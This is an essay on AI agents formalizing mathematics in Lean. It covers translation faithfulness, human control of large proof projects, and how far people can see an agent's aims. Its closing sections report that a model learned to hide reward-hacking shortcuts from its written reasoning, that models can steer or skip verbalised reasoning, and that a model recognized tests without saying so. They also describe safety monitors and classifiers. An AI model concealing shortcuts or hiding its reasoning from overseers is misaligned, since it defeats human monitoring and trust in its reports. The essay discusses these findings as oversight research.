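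This is not very worrying for the sporadic groups. If each entry names one specific group, a mistake can put the wrong group on the list but can't add many. The definition of a simple group comes from Mathlib, where people review the definitions. An overly broad entry could most easily go unnoticed among the sixteen families of Lie type, whose definitions have parameters and side conditions, so they are the best place for a reader with limited time to start. The length of the proof is also mildly reassuring, because a trivial theorem shouldn't need 43 million lines. But the agents were following a plan based on the published proof, so they might have missed a shortcut.

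One way to test whether the list includes too much is to use the classification theorem in other proofs. For instance, mathematicians prove that two elements are enough to generate any finite simple group by going through the list entry by entry. An entry that covered all finite groups would block this proof, since many finite groups need more than two generators. Later proofs can therefore complement the proof of the classification itself, which detects a list that is too short. This makes Tau Ceti's plan to build trust through later theorems more convincing.

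Another approach is to define the groups a second time, independently. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs fifteen of the 26 sporadic groups, including M₁₁, and eight of the infinite families. Lean checks the number of elements in each group and the proof that it is simple. Size isn't always enough to identify a group, because two different simple groups can have the same number of elements. The alternating group on eight symbols and a certain group of matrices, for example, both have 20,160. Höhn therefore uses finer tests where necessary, such as counting the types of elements of order two to distinguish two families whose sizes agree. A Lean proof that Höhn's groups and Tau Ceti's are the same would be strong evidence that both sets of definitions are correct.

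### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

So far the question has been whether Lean's theorem means what it should. Readers of a mathematical paper may also want to know whether the written proof is correct, and Lean's approval says much less about that. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

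is never negative when x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked for a Lean version. The model corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. Lean had verified the theorem, but the proof it had checked was no longer the user's.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper reverses a derivative, written N. The method is to split a function F into waves of different frequencies k and divide the size of each wave by a number that can be very small. This can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. To keep the sum of all the waves finite, the lemma also assumes bounds on extra derivatives of F, each of which shrinks the waves by about the same factor. The paper and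 the Lean code assume different numbers of extra derivatives:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size of F and its derivatives up to order m, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. The waves shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻³ with four extra derivatives and like (1 + |k|)⁻⁴ with five, and both rates are fast enough in two dimensions. But the Lean lemma assumes more about F, so it is weaker than the paper's lemma. In a second example, an estimate involving pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

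GPT-6 Astra found each of these discrepancies in just over three minutes, though the researchers had told it in their prompts where to look. They describe checking by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

None of this casts doubt on OpenAI's theorem. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code proves it, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean proof also doesn't use the stronger lemma. They conclude that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review, which seems right, particularly for a paper that people already find hard to follow.

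### Can a machine translate faithfully in general?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that some questions of translation are impossible to settle by any general method. They imagine a textbook whose author uses a program to list polynomials with integer coefficients. The author picks one, p, and defines s as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

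The remark is obvious if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without a solution, so neither s nor r exists. A faithful translator should then refuse to translate the remark. By the theorem, when k is at least 9, no algorithm can determine for every polynomial on the list whether s exists.

The proof uses the fact that, for any computer program, one can write a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. The number s is then the first input on which the program runs forever, so knowing whether s exists requires knowing whether the program stops on every input. This is harder than the halting problem, which concerns only one input at a time and which no algorithm can solve either. Adding more layers of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition of s makes the question harder still, without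 limit.

They also show how a translator that aims only for output Lean accepts can go wrong. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so s doesn't exist. But a Lean version can define s with a Mathlib function that returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then s is 0, r is 1, and Lean accepts the remark as an instance of 4 = 4.

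The researchers summarize the result by saying that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". This is true of a translator that must give a definite answer for every possible text, but a useful translator doesn't have to do that. Mathlib has another function that finds the smallest number with a given property, but only after the user has proved that there is one. A translator that used this function would have to leave a `sorry` in place of the proof, so readers could see that it was missing. The textbook's author needed to give the same proof anyway. Similarly, no algorithm can decide which mathematical statements are provable, but machines have still proved many of them.

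The ambiguities in ordinary mathematics are also much easier to handle. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists several formal objects that the integral sign might stand for, including the Riemann integral, the Lebesgue integral and an antiderivative. A careless choice could change a theorem's meaning, but the possibilities are few, the context usually settles which one is meant, and a translator can ask when it doesn't.

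*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) accepts the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues. It describes the Navier–Stokes mismatch as a difference between two types, the formal descriptions of what each lemma assumes and concludes. A proof of the weaker Lean lemma doesn't have the type that the paper's lemma requires. This suggests a practical test, since a program can compare types even when it can't judge the meaning of a whole paper. But someone first has to write the paper's lemma as a type, and in this example the authors did so by hand.

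The stronger argument for caution comes from a real failure. In spring 2026, researchers at Meta reported that they had translated material from 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. They had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote a response on the Lean community's forum from Jack McCarthy, who examined a book for which Meta reported success on 56% of the target statements and couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Better models have come out since, but the episode shows that checking translations with a second model isn't enough. The Meta team included Arnal and Rammal, whose later benchmark, AutoformBench, relies on statements that people wrote and checked.

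### Keeping the meaning

Even a definition that someone has checked can change meaning later. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting two Lean projects to formalize a link between the largest sporadic group and a family of functions from number theory. Guu had to ask whether the statements were right and, repeatedly, whether they still meant the same thing after the code they depended on had changed. Expert review takes a lot of work, so people are tempted to rely on the kernel and keep building. Guu calls the result "semantic debt", meaning that more and more work rests on definitions that nobody has compared with the mathematics they are supposed to express. Guu sees no technical fix and thinks users will have to rely on the judgement of maintainers and expert communities, as mathematicians always have.

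Software can at least make their work last longer. Suppose an update to a library replaced √(ab) with 0 in the definition of the geometric mean. The proof that the geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean might stop compiling, but an agent could easily repair it, because the new version is easier to prove. Tau Ceti already has agents that repair its code when Mathlib changes. If the library also contained the theorem that the square of the geometric mean is ab, no agent could repair that proof, because the theorem would be false. This safeguard works only if agents aren't permitted to change the theorem's statement.

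## Who decides what is proved, and how, when machines write most of it?

Whether agents may change a theorem's statement is one of several questions that a formal project has to settle. At a minimum, someone has to choose

- the target, meaning the theorem to prove
- its statement and definitions in Lean
- the route, meaning the argument and its lemmas
- whether to accept the finished code
- when to stop.

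A person who writes a Lean proof by hand makes all of these decisions. When agents write most of the code, people and machines divide them up, and the table shows how four projects from 2026 did so. (Math Inc. is a company whose agent, Gauss, translates proofs into Lean.)

| Decision | Sphere packing, completed by Math Inc. in February | Fermat's Last Theorem, August | Fermat's Last Theorem, published in November | Finite simple groups, October |
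|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A team of mathematicians chose it; the company chose to finish it | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's staff | Axiom's staff |
| Statement and definitions | The team wrote the main ones, and Gauss added small ones | Staff wrote one line, and agents wrote the rest | Staff supplied 60 statements and their definitions | Staff supplied a plan; the final statement is in an AI-written library |
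| Route | The team's plan | Agents, following published work, with occasional requests from a researcher | Staff supplied one sentence and 59 milestones, and agents did the rest | The published proof, except for a gap that Axiom repaired with two experts |
| Accepting the code | Lean accepted it; the team later threw it away | Lean, then a separate recheck | Lean and an automatic grader | Lean |
| Stopping | The company stopped when no placeholders remained; the team carried on | When the theorem had a complete proof | The same, within a time limit | When the classification had a complete proof |

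### The blueprint

Before AI agents, mathematicians controlled large projects mainly through a blueprint, a plan of linked definitions and lemmas written in ordinary mathematical language. Each entry corresponds to a statement in Lean. Contributors pick an entry to prove, and others can use its statement before the proof is finished. The blueprint fixes the main statements and the route to proving them, and contributors work out the details.

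Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London works this way. According to Anthropic, the blueprint for its initial phase runs to 86 pages. The blueprint ends with a request for a classification of the finite subgroups of a certain matrix group. In *Top down/bottom up*, on the Lean community's forum, Smith (2025) asked exactly how much of this classification the project needed, and added that few unclaimed tasks were left. Contributors could choose among the tasks, but the project's leaders set them and decided what would count as finishing one.

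The sphere-packing project is a good example of the choices that go into a blueprint. The problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal, non-overlapping balls can fill. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that in eight dimensions the balls fill the most space, π⁴/384 or about 25%, when their centres form a grid called the E₈ lattice. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began formalizing the proof in March 2024.

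The proof starts from a bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. Take a smooth function f that dies away quickly, isn't zero everywhere, and is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin. If its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative, then

density of any packing ≤ f(0)/f̂(0) × volume of a ball of radius ½.

Viazovska found a "magic" function for which the right-hand side is exactly π⁴/384, so no packing can do better than E₈.

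*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes several choices the team made where Lean would have accepted many others. For two inequalities, they replaced the published argument with a later proof by Seewoo Lee, a member of the team. The magic function is built from integrals along paths in the complex plane. On paper the choice of path doesn't matter, but Mathlib had the theorem they needed only for rectangles, so they chose paths made of horizontal and vertical lines. They also wrote the Lean definitions of a packing, its density and the E₈ lattice.

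Some software can now hold agents to such choices. In *Archon*, a system for formalizing research mathematics, one agent plans the strategy and others write the proofs. The user can freeze statements so that the agents can't alter them, and a separate check for drift in the blueprint runs before the planning agent starts.

### The sphere-packing dispute

The team opened its project to the public in July 2025. By February 2026 it had about 20,000 lines of Lean, but important parts were still missing. For instance, the magic function combines two simpler functions, a and b, and the proof requires that the Fourier transform leave a unchanged and reverse the sign of b. This was hard to formalize because one of the integration paths touches a line where the integrand isn't defined.

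Gauss used the team's blueprint and code to complete the proof in five days, expanding the project to about 80,000 lines. A later cleanup cut this to 60,000. Jeremy Avigad remembers Hariharan arriving at his office "looking pale" after hearing that Math Inc. had decided to show off its agent in this way. In *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (Avigad, 2026), he writes that the maintainers of Lean's library and other prominent members of the community helped the team respond. His bigger concern was that the company would declare the project "done". Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so he considered the formal proof on its own "close to worthless". The team wanted code that people could read, maintain and reuse, and wanted to understand the mathematics better along the way.

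In Math Inc.'s defense, Gauss had proved the parts about a and b that the team had not yet managed, as well as a general theorem about modular forms that the blueprint mentioned but the sphere-packing result didn't strictly need. In April the two sides published a joint paper, with Hariharan, Viazovska and Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. among its authors. Hariharan and colleagues call the complete proof "a unique achievement for formal mathematics and machine learning alike". They also acknowledge that the company's objectives differed from the project's, and hope that working together in public will lead AI companies to take objectives like the project's more seriously.

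The same paper describes what was wrong with Gauss's code. It had many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them, and it repeated patterns where a person would have written one reusable lemma. Some proofs were hundreds of lines long, while others proved trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2, or special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. The paper reports that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up. In April the team was still working out how closely Gauss had followed the intended argument.

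By October, some of the criticism was harsher. Avigad and colleagues wrote that Math Inc. had tried to "hijack" the project and that it "contributed nothing to mathematics" beyond demonstrating the technology. By then the team had thrown away the AI-generated code and was redoing the work, with plenty of help from AI.

That last detail means the objection wasn't to using AI. The two sides agreed on the target and its definitions, which the company took from the team, but disagreed about when the project was finished. For Math Inc.'s demonstration it was enough that no placeholders remained, while the team needed a usable library. "Nothing" seems a little too strong, since Gauss did show that the blueprint could lead to a complete proof. But this was less valuable to the team than a library would have been, and the announcement risked making the remaining work look unnecessary to everyone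 else.

Publishing a blueprint therefore lets its authors control the route the proof takes as long as they are the ones doing the work, but it also gives anyone with a strong enough agent most of what they need to finish first.

### Free splitting on Prove2Me

Prove2Me, the platform where agents post sketches and prove one another's lemmas, separates the roles of people and machines more explicitly. A person called a captain proposes a "mission", made up of a main theorem, the definitions it relies on and a list of milestone lemmas. An agent can write all of this in Lean, but the captain has to confirm each statement individually. A moderator then reviews the mission, and nobody can edit the statements after publication.

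Below that level, any agent can split any open statement into new lemmas, and no person has to check them. Chen and colleagues argue that this is safe because the result depends only on the statements that people checked and on Lean accepting the proofs of those statements.

A captain would normally need to read Lean to check the statements. The platform instead gives the Lean code to a separate agent that hasn't seen the original source. The agent translates the code back into ordinary mathematics, and the captain compares the translation with the source. For a statement about one of Paul Erdős's problems, the translation made explicit that the Lean version included the case n = 0 and that an empty product counted as 1. This helps people notice details that a paper leaves out. But the captain has to trust the translation, which could hide a mistake in the Lean code if the agent misreads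 it.

Agents can also overrule one another by proving that a statement is false. In the mission on the Sensitivity Conjecture, one agent posted a sketch that relied on the lemma `gotsman_linial`. The lemma lacked a condition for a boundary case, and another agent disproved it. The first agent then posted a corrected version, which completed that branch of the proof.

Milestones matter for coordination as well as trust. Without them, several agents might each write their own version of the same lemma, and proofs that used one version couldn't use the others. When a captain fixes one version in advance, all the agents can build on it. Setting the milestones also lets the captain decide much of the proof's route, though the agents still choose how to reach each one.

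### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

In August 2026, Anthropic left more of the work to its agents than is typical in a mission. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University designed Prove2Me, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's account, the only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was the theorem's one-line statement. Over 11 days, dozens of agents wrote the remaining statements, checked one another's work and proved the results.

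Peng's instructions mostly concerned priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and a request to finish Mazur's theorem, a result about elliptic curves, soon. The agents also had a great deal of guidance from published work. They followed the 1995 exposition, took the opening steps from Buzzard's blueprint, and adapted 106 files from his project and an earlier one on a special case of the theorem.

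Within that outline, agents made choices that people learned about only afterwards. On the sixth day, a remark from a human reviewer prompted an agent to reread a finished part of the proof and check which of Barry Mazur's arguments that part used. The agent concluded that it followed one from 1977 rather than the 1978 argument that, in the agent's view, people usually cite.

Even the priorities depended on the agents, because people had to rely on the agents' estimates of how hard each part would be. On the fifth morning, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step marked "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an agent had already proved the hard part in another form. People who use estimates like these to decide what the agents should work on next have less control than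 it might seem.

Prove2Me's checks can't rule out circular arguments, because the platform checks each theorem separately and assumes the lemmas its proof cites. In principle, the proof of A could assume B while the proof of B assumed A, and both would pass. Anthropic therefore planned a separate recheck that would recompile every proof and confirm that the links between theorems contained no circles. On the night the platform marked the theorem as proved, a team member asked in a chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent decided that its reply had to mention that this recheck was still to come.

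Buzzard continued his own project, which has £1 million in funding over five years. In the Xena post about Anthropic's proof, he explains that he promised his funders more than a proof. He is formalizing a more modern argument, adding basic objects of number theory to Mathlib, and writing a document that will let people explore the proof. Anthropic's code does none of these, though it does part of what he promised and in some respects goes further. Buzzard was also enthusiastic about what the run had achieved. His project was less vulnerable to being overtaken than the sphere-packing one because he was formalizing a different proof, which Anthropic hadn't completed.

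The second run was meant to do without both Prove2Me and the researcher. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as in August, and their proof was a little under two million lines, a seventh as long. A lead agent assigned work to the 999 others, and they used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Nobody steered the agents during the run, although the software sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left.

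But Anthropic had settled much more before the start than it had in August. The agents received

- 60 statements to prove, of which 59 were milestones on the way to the theorem
- the definitions that those statements use
- a one-sentence sketch of the route
- 47 lemmas, already proved, from the August run.

So the steering had moved from the middle of the project to the start. In August the agents had to write the intermediate statements, and they repeatedly caught one another posting false ones. On the ninth day, for example, they corrected a false statement less than three hours before the branch that relied on it was complete. In the second run the milestones were set in advance. The result is strong evidence that agents can carry out a plan of this size without supervision, but weaker evidence that they could have made the plan. It's hard to say why the new proof was so much shorter,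 because the model, tools, number of agents and starting material had all changed.

The 47 lemmas in that starting material came from the August run, in which agents wrote everything except the final statement. So a decision a machine makes in one project can become a fixed starting point for the next.

### A plan for the classification

Axiom's project on the classification of finite simple groups had a larger staff. On the project's website, Cureton and colleagues list 31 contributors, eight for mathematics and most of the others for engineering. They chose to follow the original, first-generation proof, which Axiom describes as the work of about 100 mathematicians in more than 500 articles. They gave the agents an initial blueprint with 108 milestones, based on 139 papers and books.

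Who drew up that plan is less clear. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, attributes the division into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks to AxiomProver, the company's system of agents. If so, machines prepared much of the plan that the staff gave the agents. The staff still chose which proof to follow, which largely determined what the milestones could be.

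Following a published proof wasn't enough, because the proof had problems. Most were minor, but 34 were significant enough to need resolving. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. According to 虎嗅网, a 1986 proof of the theorem relies on a claim that fails for PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements.

When a step like this turns out to be false, one can look for a weaker claim that is still strong enough, or avoid the step altogether. Axiom and two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, together found another route. It uses a new theorem called "preservation of simple tops", which builds on Solomon's work from 1976. The original plan hadn't provided for people and machines to share the choice of route in this way.

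A team based at Tsinghua University has been working towards the same classification but organizes the work differently. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes their system, FormaTheoria, which starts from the original literature and identifies the earlier results it needs on its own. It works on independent tasks in parallel but makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. When something is doubtful, it pauses and refers the question to a person. By August 2026, after about six months, it had produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean and proofs of four major theorems.

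This saves people time because they look only at the difficult cases, but the system decides which cases those are. If it misreads a definition with complete confidence, it won't flag it for review.

In all of these projects, people still chose the main target. For the largest projects, a company with a lot of computing power usually makes that choice. Axiom's *Notes from the frontier* reports that the company announced formal versions of Faltings' theorem, the Weil conjectures and the foundations of cluster algebras in November alone.

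Smaller targets now cost much less to formalize. Between mid-June and the end of July, contributors to Prove2Me formalized material from a textbook on bandit algorithms, methods for making repeated choices under uncertainty. Chen and colleagues report that the work took six agents and 13 days, produced 151,000 lines, and cost about $400 in subscriptions. An earlier project on a combinatorics textbook produced 130,000 lines with 30,000 agents, at an estimated cost of $100,000. The comparison is rough because the books differ, the later models were stronger, and a flat-rate subscription can cost much less than paying for each token.

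Anthropic researchers had agents formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. This took three days and three personal subscriptions. If costs stay at this level, a single mathematician can choose a substantial theorem to formalize without a company or a grant.

### How much control did mathematicians want?

Collins and colleagues surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025, just before agents came into wide use. Of the 27 who gave usable answers about how they wanted to divide the work with AI, 18 (66.7%) wanted to use it but keep high-level creative or strategic control. Four (14.8%) never wanted to use it.

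The answers also suggest that many people would let AI handle the formal details as long as they still decided how the proof would go. About 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but only 41% mentioned using it to discover proofs. Among those who wanted help with formalization, a third wanted AI to do all of it.

In the same study's experiment, each of the seven participants translated six written proofs, three with any AI tools they liked and three without, for 42 trials in total. A trial counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. AI tools raised the probability of a correct result by 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50).

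The tools had no clear effect on time. They added an estimated 7 minutes or so, but the interval ran from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes lost. With only seven participants, the experiment could easily have missed a useful saving. Six of them used more than one tool, often choosing different tools for different parts of a problem. The participant who left most of the work to AI had limited experience of Lean and mathematics, and got only one problem right.

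Both parts of the study were small. Survey participants came mainly through mailing lists and the social network X, and most participants in the experiment were postgraduates or postdocs. The theorems and their proofs were provided, so the experiment couldn't test who would choose what to prove or how to prove it when that choice was open.

People may also say they want control and then use little of it. In the more recent trial of Lea, the mathematician mostly confirmed the agent's proposals. This was partly by design, but it illustrates a difficulty that the 2025 survey couldn't address. Keeping control of a completion model mostly means rejecting bad suggestions, but keeping control of an agent requires understanding its plan well enough to object, which takes more effort than agreeing.

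### What libraries accept

Reviewers for a shared library can reject code that Lean has accepted. Mathlib relies on expert reviewers, who look at much more than correctness. Anthropic says that its August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. The sphere-packing team has already contributed some of its human-written code to Mathlib, including the definition of E₂, a function that the magic function depends on. Review gives people real control, but reviewers can't read millions of lines a week.

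Newer libraries have therefore adopted different rules. At Tau Ceti, people write the plans, and AI systems write and review the code. Every plan must connect with material already in Mathlib or Tau Ceti. According to Chen and colleagues, the library also excludes frontier results, such as those in recent research papers. With these rules, people limit what the AI systems may build instead of reading everything they have built.

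*AINTLIB*, a number theory library that AI agents maintain, is more permissive. Its reviewers are AI systems, and its standards are "deliberately relaxed". All its projects use the same version of Mathlib, which the library updates daily, and any result can build on any other. Agents running Claude continually clean up accepted code, generalize results and break them into smaller pieces. Contributors may leave a `sorry` in unfinished work, so anyone who cites one of the library's theorems should first check that it doesn't depend on an unfinished proof.

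Prove2Me takes nearly the opposite approach to changes. Anyone with an agent can add a theorem, but no one can edit it afterwards, so the meaning of a statement never changes after a proof cites it. But a clumsy statement also stays in the library for good, and the only remedy is to post a better one beside it. *AINTLIB*'s agents can replace a clumsy statement everywhere at once, but then somebody has to make sure that the new version means the same as the old one.

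## How much can a person see of what the machine is aiming at?

Whatever rules a library sets, Lean stores statements and proofs, not an agent's reasons for writing them. Mathematicians who want those reasons have to look elsewhere, and where to look depends on what they mean by "aim".

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that, for three nonnegative numbers,

abc ≤ ((a + b + c)/3)³.

This is the inequality between the means for three numbers instead of two. The model suggests starting with a lemma about four nonnegative numbers:

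abcd ≤ ((a + b + c + d)/4)⁴.

The exchange is invented, but the mathematics is a well-known argument by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Someone who hasn't seen it might well wonder why solving a problem about three numbers requires a fact about four numbers.

### Four kinds of aim

The formal goal is completely visible, because Lean displays the four-number lemma together with its hypotheses.

It is harder to see what the lemma is supposed to do for the proof. Here the idea is to set d to the mean of the other three numbers, m = (a + b + c)/3. The mean of all four is then still m, so the lemma gives abc·m ≤ m⁴, and dividing by m gives abc ≤ m³. (If m is 0, all three numbers are 0 and the inequality is obvious.) None of this appears in the lemma's statement. A person could learn it from a comment in the file, an entry in the blueprint or the model's written reasoning. The finished proof would also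 show it, but by then the person has already accepted the suggestion.

A third kind of aim is the objective the developers trained the model on. If they rewarded it for proofs that Lean accepted, it may suggest this lemma because similar lemmas led to accepted proofs in training. ByteDance also penalized Seed-Prover for starting on a theorem without first writing lemmas, so a model trained that way might suggest a lemma out of habit, even when a direct proof is easy.

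Developers usually describe these objectives only in outline. For a 2025 model, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use theorem-proving data, and a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. A mathematician can learn from this what sort of material the model was trained on, but not exactly what was rewarded. Even an exact description would leave some doubt, because different tendencies can earn the same reward. A model that tends towards general theorems and one that tends towards famous textbook arguments could both have suggested the four-number lemma.

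Finally, the model may have a longer agenda, a direction it keeps to over many suggestions. After the lemma for four numbers, it might propose one for eight and then one for sixteen, on the way to a theorem about any number of terms. Cauchy's proof continues this way, covering every power of two and then filling in the remaining cases with copies of the mean. But the four-number lemma alone is not evidence of such a plan, since the three-number proof also uses it. To find out, the user could tell the model that the project ends at three numbers and see whether it still proposes the lemma for eight.

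An agenda of this kind can be benign, and a good teacher often has one. The goals that DeDeo calls "only partially transparent" seem to be mostly purposes and longer agendas, the two kinds that are hardest to read from the code or look up in a developer's documents.

### Reading what the model writes

Most current models write out some reasoning before they act, and this is often the most direct evidence of a lemma's purpose. Anthropic published verbatim excerpts of such reasoning from the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They include a "beautiful route" that one agent considered and gave up, which the finished code does not show. But Anthropic selected the excerpts, so they may be clearer than most of what the agents wrote.

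In the second Fermat run, as Martin describes it, the agents kept their plans in the same repository as the Lean files. The plans, and the notes in the shared database, should explain many of the choices, but nobody could read everything the agents wrote. At 300 tokens a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need more than 50 years to read two billion tokens. Anthropic used software to supervise the run for safety. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions offline. Anyone who wanted an overview of what 1,000 agents were trying to do would need software for that too.

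The model's written reasoning may or may not reflect what actually led to its suggestion. Researchers call it faithful if it does (a different sense from a faithful translation into Lean). *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong definition. Suppose a model is asked for 3 × 4 + 5 and writes 12 + 5 and then 17. Both lines are correct, which is enough for the weak definition. But the model might have got 17 directly from the question and written 12 + 5 only because worked answers usually contain such a line. To test for the strong definition, a researcher changes 12 + 5 to 13 + 5 and lets the model continue. It will answer 18 if it relies on that line and 17 if it ignores it.

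*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests of this kind, which Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023. The table applies them to the four-number lemma, assuming the model first wrote down the trick of setting d equal to the mean.

| What the researcher does to the reasoning | Sign that the model relied on it |
|---|---|
| Removes it and asks for a lemma straight away | The model suggests a different lemma |
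| Inserts a mistake, such as d = a + b + c | The suggestion changes |
| Rewords it without changing the meaning | The suggestion stays the same |
| Replaces it with meaningless filler | The model suggests a different lemma |

On easy problems, many models rely little on the reasoning steps they write. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on grade-school mathematics and on classifying text as positive or negative. A step counts as necessary if the answer changes without it. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, depended more on their steps. But when classifying text, Grok-4 depended less on its steps in its reasoning mode than in its ordinary mode.

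Other experiments put a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions doing so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen of the Codex or Prove2Me papers) that reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

Hints are also common when a person and a model write a proof together. The user might remark that four numbers could be easier than three, and the model might then suggest the four-number lemma with an explanation that never mentions the remark. The user could easily mistake the suggestion for independent support for their own idea.

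A model's written reasoning may reveal more about its aims in research mathematics than these tests suggest. A strong model can solve a grade-school problem without writing anything down, so the steps it writes may be there only for the reader. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model probably does need it for a long proof. The paper also cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, so a long explanation doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer.

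Reasoning can be accurate and still leave out something important. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can catch the factors that matter. If the model explained the trick with the mean correctly but didn't mention that it was working toward the cases of eight and sixteen numbers, a reader would understand the lemma without knowing what it was for.

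Mathematicians can check the mathematics in a model's explanations, which gives them an advantage over most people who read such explanations. Setting d equal to the mean proves the three-number inequality, whether or not this was why the model suggested the lemma. The user can also ask for a proof sketch first, so that Lean checks the step from four numbers to three before anyone works on the lemma. No sketch can show why the model chose Cauchy's argument over a shorter one, so the faithfulness of the written reasoning matters most for questions like this.

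### When training changes the reasoning

A developer can make a model's written reasoning less informative without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without properly doing the task) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well.

According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

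The change in that share understates the problem, because the shortcuts also became more common. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts there were, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 by the end, and unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, roughly fourfold. Anyone who judged the run by its written reasoning would have thought it was going well.

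Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. There the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger ones. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

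A company that trains a prover could easily make the same mistake with good intentions. Mathematicians might prefer not to read "this is ugly, but Lean will accept it", so the company might penalize such remarks in training. The model would then probably write equally ugly proofs without the warning.

Some models can also control their written reasoning when asked to. Cheng noted in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro still did better than all current models on a benchmark of this ability. The benchmark didn't exist when the model came out, so nobody knew this then. The ability makes it easier for a model to hide things, though it isn't evidence that the model does so.

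### Reading internal activity

Newer models also need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the argument that hard mathematics forces a model to write out its reasoning, since a problem that needed written steps last year may not need them now.

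The alternative is to look inside the model. DeDeo's essay mentions that code-completion models have hidden states, which might be analogous to mental models of the task. These states are long lists of numbers, called activations, that a person can't read directly.

One way to translate them is a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model:

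1. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description of it in ordinary language.
2. The second copy receives only the description and produces an activation ĥ.
3. Training rewards both copies when ĥ is close to h.

The description therefore has to contain enough information about h for the second copy to rebuild it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the method to examine the model and found cases where it apparently recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. They supported these findings with independent methods.

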